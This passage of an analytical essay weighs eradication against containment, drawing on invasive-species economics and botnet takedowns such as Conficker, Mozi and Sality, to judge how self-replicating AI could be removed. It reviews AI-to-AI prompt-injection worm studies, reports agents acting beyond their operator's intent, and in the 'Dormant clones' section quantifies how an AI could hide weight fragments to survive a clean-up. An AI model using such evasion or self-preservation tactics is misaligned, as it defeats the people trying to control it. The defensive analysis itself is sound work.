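Sharov and Liebhold (1998) modelled this choice in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*. In their model, managers choose the speed at which the population front advances. Lower speeds cost more, and a negative speed means the population retreats until it is gone. The net benefit can have two peaks, one for eradication and another for slowing the spread.

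There are two peaks because spending on eradication ends once the population is gone. Holding a front in place costs more than slowing it, and the spending continues indefinitely. Pushing the front back costs even more each year, but only for a limited time. Sharov (2004), in a later paper with the same title, treats the managed area as a barrier zone that moves with the front.

The table applies this reasoning to a 100 km front, using invented costs and a 5% discount rate. Without control, the pest would advance 20 km a year into unlimited forest. Each figure is the total present value of damage and control costs, in millions of dollars, so the lowest in each column is best.

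| Policy | Infested 50 km deep, damage of $100 per km² a year | Infested 500 km deep, damage of $100 | Infested 500 km deep, damage of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 90 | 180 | **18** |
| Slow it to 8 km a year, for $0.5 million a year | 52 | **142** | 23 |
| Hold it still, for $3 million a year | 70 | 160 | 70 |
| Push it back 10 km a year, for $6 million a year until it is gone | **28** | 173 | 116 |

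Eradication is best for the small infestation because it takes only five years. For the large one it takes 50, so slowing the spread costs less overall. If the pest does little damage, the cheapest policy is to leave it alone. Sharov and Liebhold reached the same general conclusion, and found that stopping a front completely is the best policy only if a natural barrier helps. *Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species* (2023) considers thinning the population in a zone without eliminating it, and finds that the best strategy depends on the species' demography.

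The model assumes that managers know where the front is and can move it by spending money. Neither assumption fit the ash borer in 2002. If half of the infestation is outside the area managers have mapped, spending more to clear that area will not move the real front.

### The permanent dividend and the weakest participant

The economist Scott Barrett has applied similar reasoning to disease. Eradication has a permanent benefit because countries can stop vaccinating. But no country gets that benefit until every country has eliminated the disease, so the result depends on the weakest participant.

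Suppose eliminating a disease within its borders would cost a country $50 million, and ending vaccination would save it $10 million a year, worth $200 million at a 5% discount rate. Ignoring any other benefits, the country should pay only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that all the others will eliminate the disease too. Countries that doubt this can therefore stop a campaign that every country would gain from completing. Richer countries may need to pay for the work elsewhere, as donors did for smallpox and polio.

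Containing the spongy moth depends much less on full participation than eradicating it would. Minnesota's missed season probably let the moth advance there, but it did not undo the treatments in Virginia. If one state in ten dropped out, the programme would keep much of its value, but an eradication campaign with the same gap would fail.

### What predicted success

Pluess and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested common beliefs about eradication against 136 campaigns targeting invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Only the extent of the infestation was clearly related to the outcome, with local campaigns succeeding more often than regional or national ones. The outcome was not clearly related to how quickly managers reacted, how much they knew about the species or whether they worked on an island.

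Delay still matters despite the result for reaction time, mainly because it lets an infestation grow. In five years, a fast insect may cross a state, while a slow-moving weed may still be confined to one field. It is more surprising, after the rat campaigns, that islands had no effect, but insects and plant diseases may reach islands more easily than rats do. Managers also choose which infestations to attack, so the data cannot show what would have happened in the cases they judged hopeless.

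### A rule for choosing

These cases suggest comparing the cost of an eradication attempt with the money it would probably save. Let *E* be the cost of the attempt, *p* its chance of success and *Y* the number of years that matter. Let *H* be the yearly cost of holding a line, and *M* the yearly cost of surveillance and removing new arrivals after eradication. Leaving out discounting, eradication is the cheaper choice if

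E < p × Y × (H − M)

A larger infested area at discovery raises *E*, a low detection probability reduces *p*, and frequent reinvasion raises *M*. If eradication fails this test, containment is worthwhile only if it prevents more than *H* in damage each year. Otherwise, people should protect only what they value most.

The rule favours eradicating spongy moths in Oregon, where colonies are small, traps are sensitive and new moths rarely arrive. Along the eastern front, *M* would be nearly as high as *H*, because moths would keep arriving from the infested states. For the ash borer, *p* was close to zero, and a containment line was of little use because nobody could tell where the beetles had already spread.

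### Illustration: 50 machines and 500,000

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule would work for an AI replicator. Suppose defenders find active copies on 50 machines belonging to one company, and their searches miss one infected machine in 1,000. The chance that they miss none is 0.999^50, or about 95%. Removing the copies costs $500,000. Holding a line around the network would cost $2 million a year, while surveillance and one new incident a year after eradication would cost $300,000. Over ten years the expected saving is

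0.95 × 10 × ($2 million − $0.3 million) = about $16 million

which is more than 30 times the cost of the attempt. Defenders should try to eradicate the copies. That would change if people frequently launched new replicators from stored weights. If each incident cost $100,000 to remove and surveillance cost $200,000 a year, 18 incidents a year would bring *M* up to $2 million, and eradication would save nothing.

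Now suppose the copies are on 500,000 machines with owners in many countries. If defenders still miss one in 1,000, about 500 infected machines remain, and the chance of having missed none is effectively zero. To restore a 95% chance of missing none, they could miss only one in ten million. A few thousand owners who cannot be reached or who refuse to help would make that impossible, so the attempt would fail the test however little it cost.

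Defenders would then have to decide whether to try to contain the AI's spread. If patching machines, blocking traffic and removing copies cost $50 million a year, these measures would need to prevent more than that in yearly harm. If they also kept R below 1, including for copies on machines that defenders could not reach, the active population would eventually die out. Defenders would still have to continue the measures as long as anyone kept the weights. If they could not keep R below 1 at an acceptable cost, they might protect hospitals, power companies and other important networks first, much as a city pays to inject its best ash trees.

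The time available to choose eradication could be very short. Going from 50 machines to 500,000 takes about 13 doublings. If suitable machines do not run out, that would take about 15 days at the 28 hours per doubling used earlier for household devices, and about 12 hours at the 54 minutes per doubling in Palisade's server experiment. The ash borer had spread for about a decade before anyone found it.

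## Attempts to remove computer worms and botnets

A computer worm can spread around the world in a day. Defenders often find it quickly, and they have sometimes had a nearly complete list of the infected machines, but cleaning those machines has proved much harder than finding them.

Some worms build botnets, whose operators usually send orders to the infected machines through a few control servers. Defenders can seize those servers or redirect the infected machines to a server of their own, called a sinkhole. A sinkhole cuts off the operator and records the address of every machine that contacts it, but leaves the malware running on those machines.

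### Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for the Windows flaw it used. Many people had not installed the patch. CAIDA, a research group that monitors internet traffic, saw 114,911 addresses scanning for targets in the busiest hour of the first day. If the worm began on one machine early that morning, the number of infected machines doubled about once an hour, close to the 54-minute doubling time in Palisade's experiment with AI copies. But the worm may have started on many machines and spread more slowly.

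The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives one estimate of 15 million infected machines at the peak. Other researchers thought this was too high, but nearly all put the number above five million.

Every day, machines infected with the Conficker worm generated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The operator needed to register only one of these names to reach the botnet, so defenders had to block them all. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the names, which let them predict each day's list. Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names in advance.

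Conficker's operator responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains, and that let infected machines update one another directly. The group had less than three weeks to arrange to block the names. It made a few mistakes, which let the operator update nearly a million machines, but it kept most of the botnet out of the operator's reach. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), more than 300 organisations belonged to the group by that November and were still blocking the names every day.

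In 2008 the security company FireEye had tried the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. After about two weeks it ran short of money and could not continue, and the operators regained control.

Conficker's operator briefly used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software but never launched the large attacks that many experts feared. The Working Group considered this its greatest success and said its greatest failure was not cleaning the infected machines.

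### Why the infected machines remained

Six years after defenders sinkholed the Conficker botnet, nearly a million machines were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole records to study how fast infections declined in 62 countries. The operator had abandoned the botnet, so the decline came mostly from people cleaning or replacing their computers.

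In 2009 the records contained 223 million internet addresses, but this overstates the number of machines because many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in an average hour. This count misses machines that are switched off, but it shows the trend reliably.

Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. In the median country, they fell by 37% a year, or by half about every 18 months. At that rate, it would take almost 30 years for the number of infected machines to fall from a million to below one.

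Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered removal tools. Infections fell no faster in those countries than elsewhere. There were few national centres to compare, and much of Germany's work on Conficker took place before its centre opened. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

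The centres were right to focus on customers of ordinary internet providers, who owned most of the infected machines. Some providers may have ignored Conficker because its operator had lost control of it. Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. Conficker also disabled Windows updates and blocked security websites, which made it harder to remove.

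In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it could infect. People with infected machines were apparently less likely than others to buy a new computer. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari said that machines still infected "might remain infected forever".

Ignoring Conficker infections was risky even without an active operator. Of the IP addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, 15% also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6% in a day-by-day comparison, which reduces errors caused by machines changing addresses.

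The hunters on Santiago had to search for every goat, but machines infected with Conficker contacted the defenders automatically. The worm was still hard to remove because the machines belonged to other people, who had little reason to act.

More recent counts are hard to compare. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports that the security company Trend Micro recorded over 2.5 million infections in 2017, but that is a total for the year, not the number of machines infected at one time. If the decline had continued at 37% a year, fewer than 4,000 infected machines would remain in late 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the machines that stay infected longest are hard to replace. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes industrial sites where the first proper inspection in years finds 10 to 70 different worms,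 on computers too old for modern security software and too important to switch off.

### Using the botnet to remove itself

Police have sometimes used a botnet's own control system to delete the malware. In January 2021, police forces in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread mainly by email and gave other criminals access to its victims. They then sent the infected machines an update set to remove Emotet in April, which it did.

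Emotet returned in November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version. The removal had worked on the old infections, but some of the people behind Emotet were still free and could rebuild it using machines that other criminals controlled. In the terms used for island eradications, this was a reinvasion from outside rather than a resurgence of surviving infections.

The FBI deleted another botnet, Qakbot, from victims' computers under a US court order in August 2023, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. Investigators also obtained the operators' database, which listed more than 700,000 infections over four years. The database helped defenders look for other malware that Qakbot might have left behind.

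This method works only if the infected machines accept the defenders' commands. Conficker accepted only instructions that carried its author's encrypted signature, so the Working Group could not use the domains it controlled to remove the worm.

### Mirai and its descendants

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords. Its authors published the source code that autumn, and other people have been modifying it since. Police later caught the authors, but that could not remove the code from circulation.

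*New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a descendant of Mirai that was new in August 2026. The same month, *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reported that Moobot, another descendant, was still active after American authorities disrupted it under a court order in 2024.

Kimwolf, the botnet of Android TV boxes mentioned earlier, developed from Aisuru, a botnet that used Mirai's code. Aisuru grew from about 50,000 machines a day to nearly 200,000 in September 2025, according to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*. American authorities had just dismantled a rival botnet, RapperBot, so Aisuru may have taken over its devices. The timing does not prove this, but a similar effect can occur on islands, where removing one pest lets another increase.

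From October 2025, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 servers that controlled the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, but the operators usually replaced a blocked server within hours. Kimwolf grew from about 800,000 devices in mid-October to more than two million by January, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026). In December 2025, its operators began storing their servers' addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can alter.

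In March 2026 the United States seized control servers and domains belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against people suspected of running them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four botnets had infected more than three million devices. But Bada's *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026) says a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February.

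### Botnets without a central server

Some botnets, such as Mozi, pass commands directly from one infected machine to another. Mozi infects routers and cameras, and each infected device carries a copy of the malware to pass to others. In late 2023 someone used Mozi's own network to send out a program that shut the malware down, and many observers considered the botnet finished.

*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, monitored the Mozi botnet for ten months in 2025 and still found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day. A study in 2022, before the shutdown, had found about 17,000. The two studies used different methods, so the decline is uncertain, but the botnet survived. The researchers saw no new versions of the malware and no new commands, so it seems to have kept running without an operator.

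The average infection lasted about 49 hours. Mozi must therefore have caused roughly 6,000 new infections a day to keep its population steady, some of them probably in devices that had recently recovered. Its reproduction number (R) was close to 1. Newly connected vulnerable devices also helped sustain the botnet. The number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from four to 1,014 after September 2025, and the researchers suspect that someone had connected a batch of old equipment.

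Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, was more vulnerable to impostors. Each infected machine kept a list of others, checked every 40 minutes whether they were online, and accepted any machine that gave the correct reply. On 31 August 2026, investigators began replacing the real machines on these lists with sinkholes, according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026). This is similar to the idea of introducing fake collaborators among AI agents.

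The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines from Sality's operator. CircleID cites an estimate from Europol, the European police agency, that the botnet once had up to a million machines. The malware is still on those that were cut off, and it can spread through shared folders and USB drives without instructions from the operator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says the Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to notify the owners, much as the national centres did for Conficker.

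### Worms released against worms

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later someone released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004, but it scanned for new machines so heavily that its traffic overloaded networks, and organisations had to remove it as well.

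Hajime appeared in 2016, soon after Mirai, and infected the same kinds of devices. It blocked the network ports that Mirai used to get in. This protection ended whenever a device restarted, because Hajime ran only in temporary memory and did not repair the underlying weakness. It had no attack functions, but its unknown author could have added some at any time.

Welchia left machines better protected but Hajime mostly did not, which is a reason to judge such worms by what they repair rather than by how many machines they reach. Both entered computers without permission, so a government that released a similar program would need legal authority in every country the program might reach. The government would also need to control how fast the program spread, since Welchia did its damage by spreading too fast.

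### The epidemic threshold

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses. In the simplest version of their model, owners clean infected machines but do not repair the weakness, so a machine can be infected again. If *i* is the share of machines infected, then

di/dt = b × i × (1 − i) − i/T

The factor (1 − *i*) appears because attacks on already infected machines cause no new infections. If R (*b* × *T*) is above 1, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R.

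Suppose R is 4, so 75% of machines are infected. If owners clean their machines twice as fast, R falls to 2 and half the machines are still infected. The infection disappears only when they double the speed again, which brings R down to 1. A cleaning campaign can therefore achieve little for a long time and still be close to success.

This model assumes that any machine can infect any other. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani studied networks in which a few machines, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Let *k* be a machine's number of links, and let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which machines recover. Then approximately

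R = λ × (average of k²)/(average of k)

The square appears because a hub is both more likely to catch an infection and able to pass it to more machines. The table compares two invented networks with the same average number of links.

| Network | Average of *k* | Average of *k*² | R if λ is 0.05 | λ needed to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine has 10 links | 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 99% have 5 links and 1% have 505 | 10 | 2,575 | 12.9 | 0.004 |

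An infection that would die out in the first network spreads easily in the second. If the largest hubs keep growing as the network grows, the average of *k*² also grows without limit and the threshold shrinks towards zero. Real networks are finite, so some threshold remains, but it may be too low to help defenders.

Defenders who repaired machines at random in the second network would have to reach about 92% of them to bring R below 1. Repairing only the hubs, which are 1% of the machines, would bring R below 0.25. Contact tracing has a similar advantage, since it tends to find people with many contacts.

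Hubs matter most when an infection follows existing links, such as email contacts, but Conficker and Mozi could also scan for any vulnerable address. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 long-lived devices, 0.02% of Mozi's network, that appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. They suggest removing such devices to disrupt the network's communication. Removing them might not stop the infection, because a device that has lost its contacts can still scan for targets and copy the malware to them.

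Defenders also have to act quickly. In 2003 David Moore and colleagues simulated defences against Code Red, a worm from 2001. To keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines, defenders had to react within about 20 minutes if they blocked the address of each infected machine. They had about two hours if they blocked the worm's code, because one filter worked against every copy. Most of the internet's major networks also had to take part. An AI replicator that changed its software from copy to copy could remove the advantage of blocking by code.

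### Infections passed between AI agents

Researchers have also begun to study infections that spread between AI agents as text. An infected agent stores a malicious instruction and passes it to other agents. The agent does not copy its model, so it is not an AI replicator, but the instruction can still behave like a worm.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials on a widely used agent platform, and the infection succeeded in 63% of them. If each infected agent exposed two others and that rate held, it would infect about 1.3 others on average (R ≈ 1.3). But the infection weakened as agents reworded it, and the longest chain covered five steps. Isolating the agents with the platform's own security settings stopped the infection completely, though the researchers found almost no public installations with those settings on.

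*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated people whose private assistants only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged, and never communicated directly. In the larger simulations, the infection still reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps. Strict limits on the assistants' outside connections would have removed the mechanism the main experiments relied on.

Both studies took place in controlled environments, so they do not show how far an infection would spread among real users. They do suggest that deleting the instruction from an agent's memory would leave the agent as vulnerable as before, and an infected document in someone's folder could reinfect it. Such documents are a reservoir, so defenders would have to either clean them as well as the agents or make the agents resistant.

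### How long defenders could wait

Defenders can often take down control servers in days, but infected machines tend to take years to disappear, as people replace them. An AI replicator that carries its own weights may have no control server to seize. Agents that use a model hosted by someone else have a similar weak point in the server that hosts it, although Kimwolf's operators showed that a determined group can quickly find a new server.

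Waiting for people to replace their machines would not work against a replicator that was still spreading. If cleaning and replacement caused all of Conficker's 37% yearly decline, the average infected machine stayed infected for about two years. At that rate of removal, any replicator that made more than one copy every two years would have an R above 1. A replicator that took 28 hours per copy, the figure used earlier for the household devices in Anthropic's study, would have an R of about 670.

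An active AI copy might not last as long as Conficker did. Owners seldom noticed Conficker because it used little computing power, but a large model would slow its host and could fill an expensive graphics processor.

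## Proposals for removing replicating AI, judged against the campaigns

Some owners might wipe a computer that an AI replicator had slowed down, but owners acting alone never got rid of the Conficker worm. Since late 2025, researchers and American government agencies have published more organised plans, which cover stopping the harm in much more detail than removing the last copy.

### Three emergency options with global reach

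*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the worst case, an AI that is spreading around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, looked for technical measures the United States could take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic proposal is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion releases an electromagnetic pulse, which at full strength could put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 km², so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Like a rat eradication campaign that baited only a tenth of an island,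 with pellets many of the rats would not eat, this could leave copies of the AI running both outside the covered area and within it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate, and the damage to power grids might harm people more than it harmed the AI.

Vermeer's next option, shutting down the internet, could take three forms:

- **Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are American, so Vermeer thinks this may be the most practical form. But stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
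- **Withdrawing the routes that networks use to reach one another.** The United States would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably foreign.
- **Cutting physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Hundreds of other exchange points would remain, as would satellites and private cables.

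A complete shutdown would bring *b* close to zero but would not remove the existing copies, which people would still have to find. If they removed each copy after an average of *T* days, the expected number left after *t* days would be *N* × e^(−*t*/*T*). With 10,000 copies, defenders would need about 12 days for a 95% chance of removing them all if *T* were one day, and about a year if *T* were 30 days. Vermeer points out that they would also have to organise the work without the internet, which would presumably make *T* longer.

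His last option is to release specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter-killer" AI would spread in the same way but delete any copy of the rogue AI it found. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, though still highly speculative.

Digital vermin would work somewhat like vaccination. If they filled a share of the suitable machines and the replicator could not remove them, R would fall by the same share. To bring an R of 2.2 below 1, they would have to occupy about 55% of the machines and stay there, so owners would lose those computers to the vermin instead of the replicator. Vermeer also expects that the vermin would have to modify themselves to compete, and he treats a built-in off switch as optional because the rogue AI might exploit it. Both choices look unwise given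 what happened with myxoma virus, which evolved to spread better but kill fewer rabbits. Welchia overloaded networks even though it could not evolve.

Of these options, only hunter-killer AI could remove copies from machines worldwide without destroying the machines. Governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the replicator would have to use whatever computing power it could find. However, Vermeer doubts that a hunter-killer could be free enough to win and still remain under human control. It also could not reach a copy stored on a disconnected disk.

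He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare with partners and concentrate on prevention. His conclusion is convincing for the extreme case he chose, but he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which would be more useful against a small population.

### Containment before neutralisation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off data centres, networks, power or other things it depends on, but may not destroy it. Neutralisation then removes the threat. This has to happen before anyone lifts the restrictions, or the AI can start again from roughly where it was. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, so the two papers are not fully independent.

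He sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify.

| Class | Scale of disruption | If the AI resists control | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic shut-offs and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Shutting down networks and computing clusters, with help from other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, splitting up national networks |
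| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

When an AI resists, each measure stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. For accidents, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit breakers that trigger automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. An AI replicator does not fit neatly into either group. It might not intend to resist anyone, but it would resume spreading as soon as the circuit breaker reset.

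Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of measures once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. That would be too late for a growing population. If authorities first noticed a replicator at 1% of the threshold, they would wait while it grew a hundredfold, which takes about eight days if it doubles every 28 hours. The authorities in Darwin poisoned an entire marina when the mussels there had done little damage, because of the damage they expected later. The damage a replicator is likely to do would be a better trigger.

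### Dormant clones

Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could prepare for its own removal. It might split its weights into pieces, hide them on many household devices and leave behind a small program that follows the news. When authorities seemed to be relaxing their restrictions, the program would reassemble the AI and restart it.

An AI could survive a partial clean-up by hiding pieces of its weights on many devices. Suppose it split its weights into 100 pieces and defenders wiped 90% of the devices at random. If it had stored only one copy of each piece, it would certainly lose some. With 66 copies of each piece, spread over 6,600 devices, it would have about a 91% chance of keeping a complete set.

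*Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an online essay, argues that reinstalling every computer on Earth at once might not be enough, because the AI could have paid an unsuspecting person to keep some disks and run them later. It gives no evidence that an AI could carry out such a plan. The essay also compares the problem with removing a pirated film from everyone who has downloaded it. This comparison is fair for open-weight models, and an AI that uses published weights would not even need to hide them.

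Defenders would have some chance of finding a dormant clone because its news-reading program has to run and hold the passwords for the devices. An AI spread over household devices would also be very slow, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges.

The biggest gap in his framework is detection and verification, which the strictest measures depend on. Verification would also have to be quick. On San Nicolas, searching cost so little that managers could keep looking for cats long after they had probably removed the last one. A day without power or communications would cost so much that governments would have to stop searching while considerable doubt remained. Gruetzemacher notes that they could instead keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the equipment, but thinks this unlikely except after an enormous disaster.

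### What officials asked for in an exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants, including 17 current or former government principals and staff, played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

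The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible, and they could hardly do both. They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres.

The players lacked:

- a quick way to analyse the AI and find out where it came from;
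- a list of the systems most at risk, and a way to shut down only those;
- a weapon against the AI;
- communications that the AI could not compromise, and backups for services such as food and health care;
- an established channel to China and a detailed plan.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Their view is weak evidence about real outbreaks, because the designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The list of missing tools is more useful. Smallpox searchers in India could go from village to village, but the players did not know which systems to check or whom to call to switch them off.

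### Newer plans from governments and companies

The most detailed official guidance deals with outbreaks at their source. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise them to restrict agents' network access, watch for attempts to copy model weights, and assume that agents will find weaknesses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also recommend planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and checking that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything.

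These are sensible ways to stop the first copy from escaping. But the guidance defines an incident as something the agent did without instructions from its operator or an attacker, so a replicator that someone launched deliberately would not count.

It also does little for the outside organisations that an escaped agent reaches. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. His company may benefit from such concerns, but the delays he lists are worrying. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A replicator that doubled every 28 hours could double about 60 times in 72 days if it never ran out of machines, though a growing population would be easier to notice than a single message.

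ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not contain an escaped agent that can use other services. Responders may therefore also have to cancel the agent's passwords and permissions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports concern that agents may act faster than people can respond. In an abstract published by NIST (2026), a speaker from Amazon Web Services wrote that every phase of incident response needs rethinking for autonomous agents.

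AI companies have been rehearsing for disasters in private. Their planning focuses mainly on educating Congress, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The article also reports that most cybersecurity professionals think only AI can deal with the misuse of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would require an emergency off switch for advanced AI. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point objects that AI runs on phones, laptops and many other machines, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". A switch could still work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, if the developer tests the switch. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI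 event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a switch failed to stop an agent.

### How software differs from living targets

Speed is probably the defender's greatest disadvantage, since one copy may be able to make another within an hour. The copies are also exact, so a population that regrows from one survivor does not suffer from inbreeding. Unlike seeds in the soil, which eventually die, a weight file lasts as long as someone keeps a readable copy.

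An AI replicator might also plan ahead or disguise itself as ordinary software. A wary rat avoids traps, but it cannot find out when the trappers plan to leave, as a replicator might. There is little evidence so far on how well a replicator would hide.

Defenders have advantages that earlier campaigns lacked:

- **Replicators depend on things that people control.** Rats can live on many foods, but a large model needs particular chips, a great deal of power and often an account with a cloud company. This helps less against small models that run on household devices.
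- **Computers keep records.** Logs can show where a copy came from and which machines it contacted. An agent could alter them, so another system should store them out of its reach.
- **A company can send a repair to millions of devices at once.** Vaccinators had to visit people in person. But many owners never installed the patch that would have stopped Conficker, so repairs need to install themselves.
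- **Defenders can destroy everything on an infected machine.** They can then restore it from a clean backup, whereas conservationists have to protect the other animals on an island. This freedom has limits, since nobody can wipe every hospital and power station at once.

All four advantages are greatest where a competent owner controls the machines, while the replicator's speed and durability help it almost anywhere. Its chances of survival therefore depend heavily on where it is running.

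### Three cases

The table applies the six conditions for eradication to active copies.

| Condition | A few copies in known data centres | A slow population on household devices | A capable population in many countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal is faster than copying | Yes, if owners act at once | Possible with automatic quarantine | Doubtful |
| No copies arrive from outside | Yes, if owners control every connection | No | No |
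| Every copy is within reach | Probably | No, many devices have no active support | No |
| Defenders can detect the last copies | Probably, using logs and equipment lists | Unlikely | Very unlikely if copies hide |
| Benefits exceed costs | Almost certainly | Depends on the harm | Not for the most drastic measures, unless human survival is at risk |
| Law and society allow it | Yes, the owners can consent | Partly | Only if many governments agree |

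If the copies are running in known data centres, defenders should try to eradicate them immediately and would have a good chance of success. Gruetzemacher describes a similar period in which a capable system has just escaped and still depends on computers that people can identify. That period may be short. If 50 copies each have a 1% chance per day of setting up a copy somewhere else, the chance that none has done so is 61% after one day, 22% after three and 3% after a week.

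Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that organisations practise ordering a team of agents to stop and checking that they have lost all access. It cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part even though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. OpenAI knew where to find those agents because it was running them. If they had left working copies on Hugging Face's systems, shutting down OpenAI's own machines would not have stopped the copies.

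Even a successful clean-up might leave a stored copy of the AI, because under the new American guidance, organisations should preserve weights for investigators where necessary. These copies may help identify later outbreaks, but the smallpox escape in Birmingham is a reason to keep few of them and store them offline.

A slowly replicating population on household devices would probably be impossible to eradicate but might be possible to suppress. If each copy took 28 hours to make another, the figure used earlier, and defenders took ten days to remove each copy, R would be 8.6 and they would need to protect 88% of vulnerable devices. If removal took three days, they would need to protect 61%. If it took one day, R would be below 1 even with no devices protected.

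Conficker's history suggests that warning the owners of infected devices would be too slow. Internet providers would have to disconnect the devices automatically, and manufacturers would have to install repairs without waiting for the owners. Countries that managed this could eliminate active copies of the AI locally but would need to keep watching for new ones.

Such a population might be vulnerable if each copy of the model needs several devices. In Anthropic's test, the 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 TV boxes working together. If defenders removed a random 5% of infected boxes each day, a group of 15 would have only a 46% chance of remaining intact after one day. A replicator could keep spare boxes, but it would then need to infect more devices for each active copy. Smaller models that fit on one device would not have this problem.

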